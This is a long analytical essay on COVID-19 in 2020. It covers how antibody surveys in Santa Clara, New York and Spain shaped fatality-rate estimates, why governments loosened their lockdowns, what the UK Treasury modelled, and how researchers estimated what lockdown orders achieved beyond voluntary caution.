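Ioannidis was right that governments needed random samples and that nobody knew what long lockdowns would do, but his numbers were less accurate. He calculated, as an illustration and not a forecast, that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths, too few for anyone to notice in an ordinary flu season. About 550,000 Americans died of COVID-19 over the following year, according to a column in the Press Herald. That is about 0.17% of the whole population, so the fatality rate among those infected could not have been as low as 0.05%, his lower limit. Most of the error came from assuming that 1% of people would catch the virus, since only precautions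 could have kept infections that low. Even a fatality rate of 0.7% would have raised his total to only about 23,000.

He also asked whether the 68 American deaths so far could really grow to 680, then 6,800, 68,000 and 680,000, or whether this was "bad science fiction". The toll passed 680,000 in September 2021, despite the restrictions.

Ioannidis and Lipsitch disagreed less about policy than their headlines suggest. Ioannidis accepted that short lockdowns "may be bearable", and Lipsitch argued for social distancing without saying whether the law should require it. Lipsitch made a strong case for slowing the virus at once, but that is a weaker claim than saying governments should order everyone to stay at home.

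### How a blood survey can go wrong

Ioannidis's colleagues Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya went further in The Wall Street Journal on 24 March, suggesting that the fatality rate might be as low as 0.01% and that the United States might have only 20,000 to 40,000 deaths. They then helped run one of the first American seroprevalence surveys, in Santa Clara County, California, with Ioannidis as a co-author.

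The team recruited volunteers through advertisements and tested 3,328 of them for antibodies on 3 and 4 April, according to *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021). Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population, the researchers announced that between 48,000 and 81,000 residents had caught the virus, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. That implied an infection fatality rate of only 0.12% to 0.2%.

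Antibody tests miss some people who have had the virus and give a positive result for some who haven't. These false positives matter most when few people have had the virus. Suppose that 1% of a town has had it, and that the test detects 80% of them but wrongly gives a positive result for 1.5% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 people tested, ten have had the virus and eight of those test positive. About 15 of the other 990 also test positive, so roughly two thirds of the positive results are wrong.

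The statistician Andrew Gelman told The Stanford Daily that the true prevalence in Santa Clara County was obviously not zero, but that the study's data were "consistent with zero." He pointed out that if the test wrongly flagged 1.5% of uninfected people, it would be expected to give about 50 positives even if no one tested had been infected. The checks on the test could not rule out a false-positive rate that high.

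Researchers can correct for both errors if they know the size of each. They subtract the false-positive rate from the share who tested positive, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The table applies this correction to the unweighted sample from Santa Clara County, which has about 1.9 million residents. It uses a detection rate of 82%, from a reanalysis cited in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. That reanalysis put the false-positive rate at 0.5%, with a range of 0.2% to 1.2%. The last column shows an imaginary county where 20% of people test positive.

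| False-positive rate | True share infected if 1.5% test positive | Residents infected in Santa Clara | True share infected if 20% test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 30,000 | 24.3% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 23,000 | 24.0% |
| 1.2% | 0.4% | 7,000 | 23.3% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 0 | 23.0% |

In Santa Clara, an error of one percentage point in the test could change the estimated number of infections, and therefore the estimated fatality rate, by a factor of four. The same error would have little effect on the estimates in a place where many more people had been infected.

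The study also relied on volunteers. Someone who had been coughing in February and could not get a test had a good reason to answer the advertisement, which would make infection look more common than it was. The team published a revised version at the end of April, but Gelman and his colleague Bob Carpenter still found that the data did not support the claim of 50 to 85 infections per reported case, according to Chance's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*. A household survey in King County, Washington, that August suggested that there had been about five times as many infections as positive tests, and that 0.8% of infections were fatal (*Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA*). Testing had expanded by then, so the ratio was probably higher in April, but the fatality rate is several times the one from Santa Clara.

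### New York and Spain

New York was closer to the last column of the table. On 23 April Governor Andrew Cuomo announced that 13.9% of about 3,000 people tested at shops across the state had antibodies, as did about 21% of those tested in New York City. This implied some 2.7 million infections in the state, which, with the official toll of about 15,500 deaths, gave an IFR of a little over 0.5%. False positives could not have changed this estimate much. But shoppers were not a random sample, because people who were ill or being careful stayed at home, and the death count left out many people who had died without a test.

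Spain's health ministry ran a far better survey. Its researchers invited everyone in 35,883 households, picked at random from municipal registers, and three quarters of the people they contacted took part (Ioannidis 2020, *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*). The ministry published the first results on 13 May. Among 60,983 participants, an estimated 5.0% had caught the virus, with a range of 4.7% to 5.4%, according to *A scaling approach to estimate the age-dependent COVID-19 infection fatality ratio*.

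In *COVID-19 Infection Fatality Rate Associated with Incidence*, Kenyon (2020) used this survey to calculate an IFR of 1.15% for Spain, higher than the 0.9% in Report 9. Regional IFRs ranged from 0.13% to 3.25% and were higher where the virus had spread more. Kenyon interprets this as evidence that the fatality rate is not fixed. It could well rise when hospitals are overloaded or when the virus gets into care homes. But false positives would produce a similar pattern, because they exaggerate the number of infections most where few people were infected.

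Spain's survey also made it easier to estimate how many people the virus could kill. If 5% of Spaniards had caught it and about 27,000 had died, an epidemic that reached 60% of the population could kill about 325,000 at the same fatality rate. The survey was strong evidence that the virus had not already passed through most of Europe unnoticed. Even so, the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta argued that month that the virus was "on its way out" in Britain and had killed between 0.01% and 0.1% of those infected.

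US officials were still using much lower figures. On 20 May, a week after the Spanish results, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published five planning scenarios. Its best estimate was that 0.4% of people with symptoms would die and that 35% of infections caused no symptoms, which implies an infection fatality rate of 0.26% (0.4% × 0.65). The other scenarios used death rates of 0.2% and 1% among people with symptoms. In July the CDC raised its best estimate of the infection fatality rate to 0.65%, two and a half times as high.

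### Why later reviews disagreed

Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Lea Merone combined 24 estimates in a review published later in 2020 and got an average IFR of 0.68%, with a range of 0.53% to 0.82%. Ioannidis reviewed data from 51 locations in a paper that October and got a median of 0.27%, or 0.23% after correcting for antibodies that some tests did not measure.

Much of the difference comes from how they combined the numbers. The median gives every location the same weight, however many people were infected there. If two small places each had 10,000 infections and an IFR of 0.1%, and a large one had a million infections and an IFR of 1%, the median would be 0.1%, even though 0.98% of all the infected people died. Ioannidis prefers the median because researchers did more studies in badly hit places, which would pull an average upwards. This concern is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical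 location, but much less relevant to a British minister, who needs a figure for an old, rich country. Ioannidis's median for locations with more than 500 deaths per million people was 0.57%.

He also included studies of blood donors, though he acknowledges that these studies may underestimate infections because donors are healthier than average. That would make the fatality rate too high. But the rate could also be too low, because his review includes many places with few infections, where false positives could inflate the estimates of infections, and relies on official death counts, which missed many deaths in some countries.

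Age explains much of the rest. Andrew Levin and colleagues, in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (2020), attributed about 90% of the variation in the fatality rate between places to the age of the population and the share of older people who had caught the virus. An Imperial report that October estimated a rate of 0.23% for a typical low-income country and 1.15% for a typical high-income one. The lower figure is the same as Ioannidis's corrected median, so the two groups disagreed less about the virus than it appears from their headline numbers.

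In *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* (2021), the Canadian doctor Ari Joffe uses the 0.23% median to argue against lockdowns. He thinks even this is probably much too high, because surveys miss vulnerable people who are hard to recruit and because some people lose their antibodies or never develop any. These are real sources of error, and Imperial researchers later tried to correct for fading antibodies in their own estimates. But Joffe says little about errors that would make the figure too low, and a median across locations worldwide is a poor basis for judging a lockdown in Canada.

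### Was the virus far less deadly than feared?

Few specialists took 3.4% to be the share of infected people who would die, which was far lower. Anthony Fauci, a leading adviser to the American government, told Congress on 11 March that it was "somewhere around 1%", and the Press Herald column cites several similar estimates from February and March. Report 9 used 0.9% for Britain, and later estimates for rich countries with ageing populations were mostly between 0.6% and slightly above 0.9%. The average death rate expected by the people who informed the British decision hardly changed.

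Several comparisons make the fall look larger than it was. People compare WHO's case fatality rate to later infection fatality rates. They also compare the 510,000 deaths in Report 9's scenario without precautions to the number of people who died when precautions were taken, or an estimate for Britain to a median that includes countries with much younger populations.

The range narrowed, but later than one might expect. In March, the upper limit in Ferguson and colleagues' Report 9 was 3.5 times the lower one. In the review by Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone, it was about one and a half times, though that range describes an average over very different places and not the uncertainty about any one of them. In the second half of May, however, a minister could still find respectable estimates of 0.26% from the CDC and more than 1% from Spain, a gap about as wide as Report 9's range. By the time Spain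 published its survey, Austria and Denmark had been reopening for a month and France for two days, so they could not have relied on it when they decided to reopen.

A more exact figure would not have changed the choice much, because the ranking of policies by Ferguson and colleagues held for any infection fatality rate between 0.25% and 1%. The CDC's estimate was just inside that range. Spain's was just above it, and a higher rate would presumably have strengthened the case for suppression.

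### The risk by age

The fatality estimates changed most in their detail by age, though the main age pattern was visible early. The table compares Verity and colleagues' estimates from March with those of Levin and colleagues from later in 2020.

| Age | IFR, Verity and colleagues | IFR, Levin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 0.03% | 0.01% at 25 |
| 50s | 0.6% | 0.4% at 55 |
| 60s | 1.9% | 1.4% at 65 |
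| 70s | 4.3% | 4.6% at 75 |
| 80 and over | 7.8% | 15% at 85 |

In March the oldest group's estimated risk was already about 250 times that of people in their twenties. Levin and colleagues later estimated that the risk at age 85 was about 1,500 times the risk at 25. The early estimates were less reliable because they assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus. If young people had caught it less often, fewer of their mild cases were missing from the Chinese records, and their true risk was higher than estimated. Antibody surveys could test this assumption directly because they measured infection in each age group.

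Before the lockdown, British officials had a rough estimate of the danger and how it varied with age. The MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, the Imperial modelling group, prepared slides for SAGE that put the infection fatality rate (IFR) in China at 0.7% and noted a steep rise from the age of 50. On 22 March the government's behavioural advisers wrote that some people might feel safe because few in their own demographic group were dying, and advised that the "perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among the complacent. Wood and colleagues quote this advice as an example of officials distorting the risk, and argue that the age profile was reasonably well known in March.

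A minister could therefore have considered protecting the old and restricting everyone else less. More exact fatality rates could not show whether this would work, because it depended on how well a country could keep the virus away from its oldest people, who often live with younger people and depend on them for care. Report 9 projected that hospitals would be overwhelmed even under its best mitigation package, which included distancing by the over-70s.

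### What was still unknown in May

A positive antibody test showed that someone had probably caught the virus, but not whether they could catch it again. Report 9 had assumed short-term immunity, partly because a study of seasonal coronaviruses suggested that people rarely caught the same strain again within a year or so. Nobody could yet check how long immunity to the new virus lasted, because the first known patients had recovered less than six months earlier.

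Fatality rates also leave out survivors who stay ill. A British study in 2021 found lasting symptoms in 5% of confirmed cases and 3.4% of similar people who had not tested positive, yet 11.7% of the confirmed cases described themselves as having long Covid. Wood and colleagues argue that many studies exaggerated the problem because they had no comparison group, though they accept that patients who had been in hospital suffered long-term effects. No such studies existed in May 2020, but a government that counted only deaths was implicitly giving no weight to lasting illness.

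The date of a vaccine mattered even more for policy, because without one a lockdown might only postpone many infections, though postponing them could save lives even before a vaccine. In Spain, 1.21% of infections up to 22 June were fatal, compared with 0.76% of those between then and the end of November, according to *Retrospective methodology to estimate daily infections from deaths (REMEDID) in COVID-19*. Better treatment may explain part of the fall, and the people infected in the second period may also have been younger. In May nobody knew how much survival would improve for people infected later.

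## April and May 2020: why governments loosened

Most governments announced conditions for lifting their lockdowns before they did so in April and May 2020. In the United States, Germany, Britain and New Zealand, the conditions concerned new infections, hospitals and the ability to test people and trace their contacts. Only some included the harm the restrictions were causing, and none concerned how deadly the virus was.

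### The official conditions

| Plan | Conditions for loosening | Did cost appear? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal guidelines, 16 April | Two weeks of falling symptoms, and of falling cases or a falling share of positive tests; hospitals able to treat everyone without crisis measures | No |
| Britain, five tests, 16 April | NHS able to cope; deaths falling steadily; infections falling to manageable levels; enough tests and protective equipment; no second peak that overwhelms the NHS | No |
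| Germany, agreement of 6 May | States may reopen, but a district with more than 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week must tighten again | Not in the threshold |
| Britain, recovery plan, 11 May | Three steps, each depending on the state of the epidemic | Yes, without a figure |
| New Zealand, alert levels | Transmission, testing and tracing, border controls and hospital capacity, followed by wider effects | Yes, without a figure |
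| Sweden | No lockdown to lift; infections to stay within what hospitals could manage | Indirectly |

The American guidelines explain little about why the first states reopened. They had no legal force, because governors decide when a state reopens. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, let gyms and hairdressers open on 24 April and restaurants serve diners on 27 April, although Georgia had not had the two weeks of falling cases that the guidelines required. Donald Trump, who had announced the guidelines, said he strongly disagreed with Kemp's decision. Texas let shops and restaurants open at a quarter capacity on 1 May.

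In Germany, Angela Merkel and the heads of the 16 states agreed that each state would control its own reopening, within a limit of 50 new infections per 100,000 people per week in any district. Officials thought local health offices could still trace contacts up to about that level. This limit was the closest any of these plans came to an automatic review.

Britain announced its five tests more than three weeks into its lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that when the lockdown began, none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for when or how to end it. The fifth test ruled out only a second peak large enough to overwhelm the NHS, so ministers kept a lot of freedom to decide. Under the May recovery plan, they would also consider the economic and social effects of each step. But the plan gave these effects no weights, so nobody could tell from it how many extra infections the government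 would accept to reopen clothes shops.

New Zealand's cabinet went furthest in writing the harms of lockdown into its criteria for loosening. The Director-General of Health first had to be satisfied that the four health conditions were met. Ministers then considered the effects on the economy and society, the effects on people at particular risk, whether the public would accept and follow the rules, and whether the rules were practical. They relaxed the lockdown on 28 April and again on 14 May, and lifted almost all domestic restrictions on 9 June, when the country had no known active cases.

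Sweden had fewer restrictions to loosen. It limited gatherings to 50 people at the end of March and kept that limit through the summer, and it let upper secondary schools return to the classroom from mid-June. Its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, wanted measures that people could tolerate for a long time. He was therefore taking the burden of restrictions into account, although he didn't express it in money.

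### Did governments loosen because they knew more?

Better knowledge of the threat came too late to explain the first reopenings, since Austria and Denmark began theirs a month before Spain published its blood survey. Research can also change policy only if somebody gets the people in charge to understand it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* quotes private notes that Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in the evenings. After a meeting about schools on 4 May he described Boris Johnson as "clearly bamboozled", and on 11 June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". These are one adviser's impressions, and Johnson had other people to interpret the figures for him. Still, he probably changed his mind for reasons other than a somewhat narrower range for the IFR.

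The autumn is another test, because researchers knew the fatality rate much better by then. Northern Ireland began a four-week "circuit breaker" on 16 October, Wales a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, France a second national lockdown on 30 October and England one on 5 November. Hallett notes that scientific understanding had matured, data had improved and the second wave had been predicted from early in the pandemic, and she considers it inexcusable that the governments acted late again.

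Governments locked down again in November, when they knew more about the fatality rate, so not knowing it probably wasn't their only reason for locking down in March. Nor can they have reopened in the spring because they had found the virus to be mild. But what they learned about the virus could still have affected their decisions. A government that has become surer that a virus is dangerous should be readier to lock down when infections surge, and it can reopen between surges because it also knows how to recognise one. The level of infections would still determine when it acts.

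Better knowledge may also have changed what lockdowns included. England and France both closed their schools in March but kept them open during the November lockdowns. By then there was better evidence that children rarely became seriously ill from the virus, and parents and teachers had seen how closures harmed children. The change therefore reflected greater concern about this harm as well as better knowledge.

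### Emptier hospitals

If governments were responding to hospital capacity, we would expect them to loosen when beds became free and tighten when they filled up again. This pattern fits both the spring and the autumn in much of Europe. Leaders also cited hospital capacity to explain their decisions. On 15 April Merkel told reporters that German hospitals would reach their limit in October if R rose to 1.1, in July if it rose to 1.2 and in June if it rose to 1.3. Germany had kept intensive care beds free throughout and let smaller shops reopen from 20 April. Britain, where deaths and intensive care occupancy had peaked by 10 April, first eased its restrictions on 13 May.

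Hospital capacity does not explain when New Zealand loosened. Its hospitals were never close to full, yet it kept its strictest lockdown for nearly five weeks and relaxed it only when new infections had almost stopped. New Zealand was trying to eliminate the virus, so it needed to know that the virus was no longer spreading undetected, even if hospitals had free beds.

Conditions in hospitals also don't explain how fast each government reopened. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July, despite advice that this was high-risk, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland reopened more gradually over the summer. The four governments had the same research, and the UK Treasury paid for the same wage support in all four nations. Their epidemics were not identical, but the difference in speed seems to have depended more on how much risk ministers would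 accept.

### Costs and public pressure

The costs were large enough to worry ministers. A Treasury official told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that British output fell by over 20% between April and June, then recovered by nearly 17% as the economy reopened. At its peak in May, the government's furlough scheme was paying part of the wages for almost nine million jobs, according to *Covid and the UK Economy*, a 2022 speech by Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser during the pandemic.

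If costs drove the reopening, countries where people felt them most should have reopened first. Comparing Britain with the United States gives this some support. American unemployment reached 14.7% in April, while British unemployment never went above 5.2%, and many American states reopened before Britain did. Britain's furlough scheme passed much of the cost of lockdown on to future taxpayers, which probably made a long lockdown easier to sustain. Germany is a counterexample, because it also had a generous wage scheme but reopened well before Britain.

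The larger difficulty is that costs rose while infections fell. A minister who reopened shops in May may have been thinking about bankruptcies, empty hospital beds or both, and we can't tell which from the date. The autumn helps a little to separate these motives. The costs of the spring were still recent and public debt was far higher, but governments locked down anyway once hospitals were under threat. Costs seem to have made ministers keen to loosen as soon as they thought it was safe and slow to tighten again, but not willing to let hospitals overflow.

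Pressure to reopen differed between countries. In Michigan, protesters blocked the streets around the state capitol with their cars on 15 April. Two days later, and one day after announcing his own reopening guidelines, Trump called in tweets for people to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia. In Germany, Merkel complained of "orgies" of discussion about reopening as state leaders competed to announce it. In Britain, opinion polls that spring found strong support for the lockdown, and the pressure on ministers to end it came mainly from business groups and Conservative members of parliament.

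Governments may also have copied one another in reopening, as they apparently had in locking down in March. The Treasury followed other countries' policies closely and reported on them to the chancellor. But epidemics across Europe had peaked within a few weeks of each other, so neighbouring countries would have reopened at similar times even if each had ignored the rest.

### What the Treasury calculated

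Norway commissioned economic analyses of its measures that spring, but the British Treasury never produced an overall figure. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023), Lombardelli confirmed that the Treasury had no estimate of the cost of a lockdown or of going without one, but she objected to the suggestion that it had done no meaningful modelling.

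A statement by Beckett (2023), who took over Lombardelli's post that year, describes the Treasury's modelling. In March 2020, officials quickly built a model of how many people would miss work if the government isolated the sick, quarantined households or closed schools. In April they estimated that about a third of the economic damage to Britain would come from the pandemic's effects in other countries. Reopening shops in Britain would not prevent that part of the damage.

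Officials came closest to comparing policies in May, when they considered what would happen if running the virus "hot", with fewer restrictions and more infections, or running it "cold" succeeded or failed. If the hot strategy succeeded, output would fall less. If it failed, the government would have to lock down again, at very high cost. They concluded that controlling the virus was best for the economy.

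Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping infections low costs 10% of a year's output, while allowing more infections costs 6% if it works and 16% if it leads to another lockdown. If p is the chance that it works, the expected cost of allowing more infections is 6p + 16(1 − p), or 16 − 10p. That is below 10 only when p is above 60%, even before counting deaths. Without a forecast, a minister could still have discussed whether the chance was that high.

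The Treasury did not begin its own epi-macro modelling, which combines a model of the epidemic with a model of the economy, until the summer of 2020. In August the results suggested a possible "sweet spot" in which the government advised people to take precautions instead of ordering them to. But R stayed close to 1 under this strategy, so a small error in the assumptions could lead to a much worse outcome than under compulsory rules. Officials told the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, that he could not draw firm conclusions from the modelling.

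In her speech, Lombardelli gave two reasons why nobody could meaningfully estimate the total cost of lockdown. First, there was no reasonable counterfactual, because nobody knew what the virus would have done without a lockdown, or how frightened customers and firms would have behaved. Second, the economy kept adapting. In the first lockdown 24% of firms paused trading, but in the November one only 11% did, so a forecast of that share based on the spring would have been more than twice the actual figure.

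These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but weaker reasons not to give ministers a range. Epidemiologists had the same problem with the counterfactual in March, but they still estimated deaths under each policy and listed their assumptions. The Treasury itself had an estimate from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, that output might fall by 35% in the second quarter. That estimate was too pessimistic and didn't separate the effects of the lockdown from those of the virus, but it gave ministers some idea of the scale of the fall.

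A lack of figures can also make a policy look more costly than it is. On 21 September 2020, when ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a Treasury briefing warned that further measures were "likely to be catastrophic" for the economy. Counsel to the inquiry pointed out that the briefing contained no analysis of what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. Lombardelli accepted that this document seemed to have none, but said she didn't know what ministers had asked for or which other papers they had seen. England did not have a circuit breaker, and it locked down for four weeks in November.

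### Who saw the economic advice?

The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, examined the Treasury's part in the response through more than 50 interviews. It praised the speed of the support schemes but found that models combining epidemiology and macroeconomics played no major part in advice to ministers. The Treasury shared its real-time data with other departments much more effectively than its deeper analysis. Senior officials also vetoed a proposal for an economic and social counterpart to SAGE.

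The Institute thinks this changed the debate. From late spring, the Cabinet Office was poor at bringing the evidence together, so departments used their own analysis to support their own positions. Sunak felt he had to counter the health secretary's arguments about health with "the economic case", and by the autumn decisions had become contests between the two sides. A minister in that position has little reason to mention that an uncontrolled epidemic would also damage the economy, even if his own officials have told him so.

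In the Treasury's defence, Beckett points out that decisions on restrictions began outside the department, that much of its analysis could move financial markets, and that it sent other departments a weekly economic monitor. In its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the Treasury cited the 2021 roadmap out of lockdown as a particular success. The Institute agrees, but gives most of the credit to a new Cabinet Office team that gave all ministers the same evidence. That team had a major effect only from the end of 2020, too late for either the first reopening or the November lockdown.

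The prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that Hallett's report found advice had lacked "proper economic and social modelling" (Hansard, 2025). Scotland had a similar gap. Its Covid-19 advisory group included epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists, but nobody with direct expertise in health economics.

British ministers did consider the costs of lockdown. They knew that millions of people were on furlough and that output had collapsed, and this must have affected how they felt about each week of lockdown. But when they chose which restrictions to lift in May, they had no estimate of what each one cost or how many infections it prevented.

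### Did health and the economy conflict?

In Germany, economists and epidemiologists did the kind of joint calculation that Britain lacked. In May, researchers at the ifo Institute for economic research in Munich and the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research published *The Common Interests of Health Protection and the Economy* (Dorn, Khailaie and colleagues, 2020). They asked which value of R would cost the economy least over 2020 and 2021 if the government kept some restrictions until infections were few enough for health offices to trace.

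Looser restrictions do less damage each day but have to last longer. Suppose infections must fall to a quarter of their current level before contact tracing can take over, and each round of infection takes six days. The daily costs below are invented.

| R | Days until infections fall to a quarter | Cost per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 0.75 | 29 | 5 | 145 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 2.5 | 198 |
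| 1 | Never | 2 | No limit |

In this example, the middle policy costs the least. Dorn and colleagues also found the lowest economic cost at an R of about 0.75, which meant restrictions slightly looser than Germany's in April. They therefore supported a cautious, gradual reopening. Letting R rise to 1 would have led to more deaths and larger economic losses.

Health and economic interests thus largely coincided. Lowering R from 1 to 0.75 was better for both, but below 0.75, tighter restrictions would have saved more lives at an economic cost, so somebody had to decide how much those lives were worth. The study also measured economic harm as lost output, which leaves out most of the harm to a child who misses school. And it assumed that tracing would keep infections low after the restrictions ended, but tracing failed to do so in much of Europe that autumn.

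### Were costs sidelined?

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that governments, especially in the United States, abandoned what earlier pandemic plans had said about the costs of lockdown measures. A 2019 WHO review had rated the evidence for most measures against influenza as weak, and other planners had warned that closures would harm the poor most. In 2020, Macedo and Lee say, officials and experts stopped discussing these costs and treated people who raised them as irresponsible or worse. They quote Francis Collins, the former head of the US National Institutes of Health, who admitted in 2023 that public health officials "attach infinite value" to saving a life and none to the disruption they cause.

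Governments spent enormous sums to reduce the costs of lockdown, but this doesn't show that they weighed those costs when deciding whether people should stay at home. Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion in March 2020, and Britain's furlough scheme cost £70 billion. The British evidence supports Macedo and Lee here. *Decision making in a crisis*, an earlier Institute for Government report, praised the chancellor's support measures for their clear objectives but criticised the government for having no long-term strategy and making poor use of evidence.

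Another reply is that ministers had no time for a proper comparison. This is a reasonable defence of the decisions in mid-March, when infections were doubling every few days. It is a much weaker defence of those in May, when ministers had had two months to commission one, and weaker still for September.

Critics can also object that Macedo and Lee assume a careful count of the costs would have led to fewer restrictions. The German study and the Treasury's May scenarios both suggest that reopening too quickly could have cost more. Macedo and Lee also find that American states with longer restrictions had no clear advantage in deaths before vaccines arrived. That comparison is open to dispute because the virus reached dense cities such as New York first, before doctors knew how to treat it, and because people in every state took some voluntary precautions.

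New Zealand's government included costs in its criteria and still imposed one of the strictest lockdowns in the world. The Guardian (2026) reported that a royal commission called the country's response broadly "appropriate" and among the best anywhere, while accepting that it had left "scars". The commission's second phase concentrated on decisions between February 2021 and October 2022, according to the Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand research group, so this is not a verdict on the reopening of 2020. Two of the four lessons in the New Zealand Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Phase Two Main Report* (2026) are about economic policy and readiness for social harm.

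## How much lockdown orders changed beyond what people did anyway

Some researchers have estimated that the European lockdowns of spring 2020 saved three million lives, and others that they saved almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from their different counterfactuals, or estimates of what would have happened without the lockdowns. Any estimate of a lockdown order's benefit or cost depends on a counterfactual.

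Suppose a town's restaurants normally serve 1,000 customers a day. During an outbreak, fear alone would reduce this to 400, and an order allowing only takeaways reduces it to 300. Suppose also that the outbreak would kill 500 people if nobody changed their habits, 200 if people were cautious without an order, and 150 under the order. The order's effect is the difference from what people would have done anyway, which is 100 fewer customers a day and 50 fewer deaths. Comparing the order with unchanged behaviour would instead give 700 fewer customers a day and 350 fewer deaths, overstating both effects sevenfold.

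Caution also depends partly on what governments do, because people cannot always take on their own the precautions a government could order. In *Lockdown Effectiveness*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that some parents near San Francisco tried to keep their children at home in early March 2020, and that schools threatened to prosecute them for truancy. His own household tried to isolate two weeks before the official order but failed because one resident's employer would not allow remote work. The orders solved both problems.

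### Three million deaths averted

The best-known estimate compared actual deaths with the number expected if people had not changed their behaviour. Seth Flaxman, Samir Bhatt and colleagues at Imperial College London published it in *Nature* in June 2020. They used deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May to estimate how many people had caught the virus and how R had changed. They concluded that R had fallen by 82% on average and that government measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths, according to Wighton, in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. They credited lockdown itself with an 81% reduction in transmission. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the work in court as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

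In Flaxman and colleagues' model, R starts at a different level in each country and then changes in steps, on the dates when the government introduced one of five measures: isolation of the sick, advice on distancing, bans on public events, school closures and lockdown. Each measure has the same proportional effect everywhere, apart from a country-specific adjustment on the date of the last one. Otherwise R falls only as people become immune, which made little difference because at most 4% of the population had caught the virus. The model therefore had to attribute almost the whole fall in R to the measures, including any part due to private caution. Flaxman and colleagues did warn that their scenario without measures was "illustrative only".

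Nic Lewis, who usually writes about climate statistics, reran the model to see why it attributed nearly all the effect to lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues had used a Bayesian method, in which researchers start with assumptions about how likely each effect is and then update them with data. Lewis calculated that their starting assumptions made it 28,000 times as likely that one measure had almost all the effect as that all of them contributed equally. When he used more neutral assumptions, the model still estimated a far larger effect for lockdown than for any other measure.

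The assumed delay between infection and death mattered more. When Lewis lengthened it by three days and corrected two dates, school closures appeared slightly more effective than lockdown. He doubted that they really were, and took the result as evidence that the model could not reliably separate the effects of the measures. R also fell almost as much in Sweden, which had no lockdown, as it did elsewhere. The model could reproduce this only with a country-specific adjustment so large that Lewis estimated its probability at about 1 in 2,000.

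Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that R falls anyway as fewer people are left to infect. This cannot explain much of the 82% fall. If 4% of people are immune and everyone is equally likely to catch the virus, R falls by 4%. The effect is larger if the most sociable people catch it first. In a formula given by Wood and colleagues, R is proportional to the share of people still susceptible raised to a power that depends on how much people differ. They cite an estimate of 2.9 for that power in England and Scotland. Since 0.96^2.9 is about 0.89, R would fall by about 11%. Changes in behaviour, perhaps along with some seasonal effect, must account for most of the rest.

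Sweden also provides a rough check on the estimate of three million lives saved. Another Imperial team had projected about 35,000 deaths there in the first wave if the whole population kept its distance without a full lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died, according to Wood and colleagues. At Sweden's death rate, fewer than 225,000 of the roughly 375 million people in all 11 countries would have died, compared with 3.2 million in the scenario without measures. Alexander concludes that the estimate is at least ten times too high. But Sweden had some restrictions, and its epidemic may have been milder for other reasons. By the end of 2020 Belgium had almost twice Sweden's death rate despite locking down, so Sweden's rate is a poor guide to what Belgium's would have been without a lockdown.

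The Imperial researchers defended their estimates in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that the later course of the epidemic had confirmed them, but acknowledged that it was difficult to separate the effects of official measures from those of changes in people's movements. Deaths did keep falling, but they would have done so whether people stayed at home out of fear or because of the law.

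### Why simple comparisons mislead

Governments tend to impose the strictest orders where the outbreak is worst. Suppose that a lockdown halves deaths. A region heading for 1,000 deaths per million locks down and has 500, while a region heading for 200 stays open and has 200. Comparing the two would suggest that lockdown more than doubled the death rate. The economist Christian Bjørnskov compared countries and found more deaths where restrictions were stricter. Alexander suspects that Bjørnskov confused cause and effect in this way. The same problem makes lockdowns look more economically harmful than they are, because a bad outbreak also scares customers away.

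Governments also introduced their measures close together, between 2 and 29 March in the 11 countries in the Imperial study. If a government bans events on Thursday, closes schools on Monday and locks down on Wednesday, nobody can tell from deaths spread over the following weeks which measure worked. Researchers can compare countries that introduced measures in different orders, but they usually have to assume that each measure works about equally well everywhere.

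Lockdown usually came last, and Wood and colleagues point out that this makes it almost inevitable that deaths rise before a lockdown and fall after it. Governments lock down only while deaths or cases are rising, and every wave eventually falls. The same sequence would therefore appear in country after country even if lockdowns had caused none of the falls.

### Two sides of a border

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the effect of fear from the effect of the law by comparing American businesses that were near each other but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the Mississippi in Iowa, were not. People in all four towns saw much the same news and probably had similar fears.

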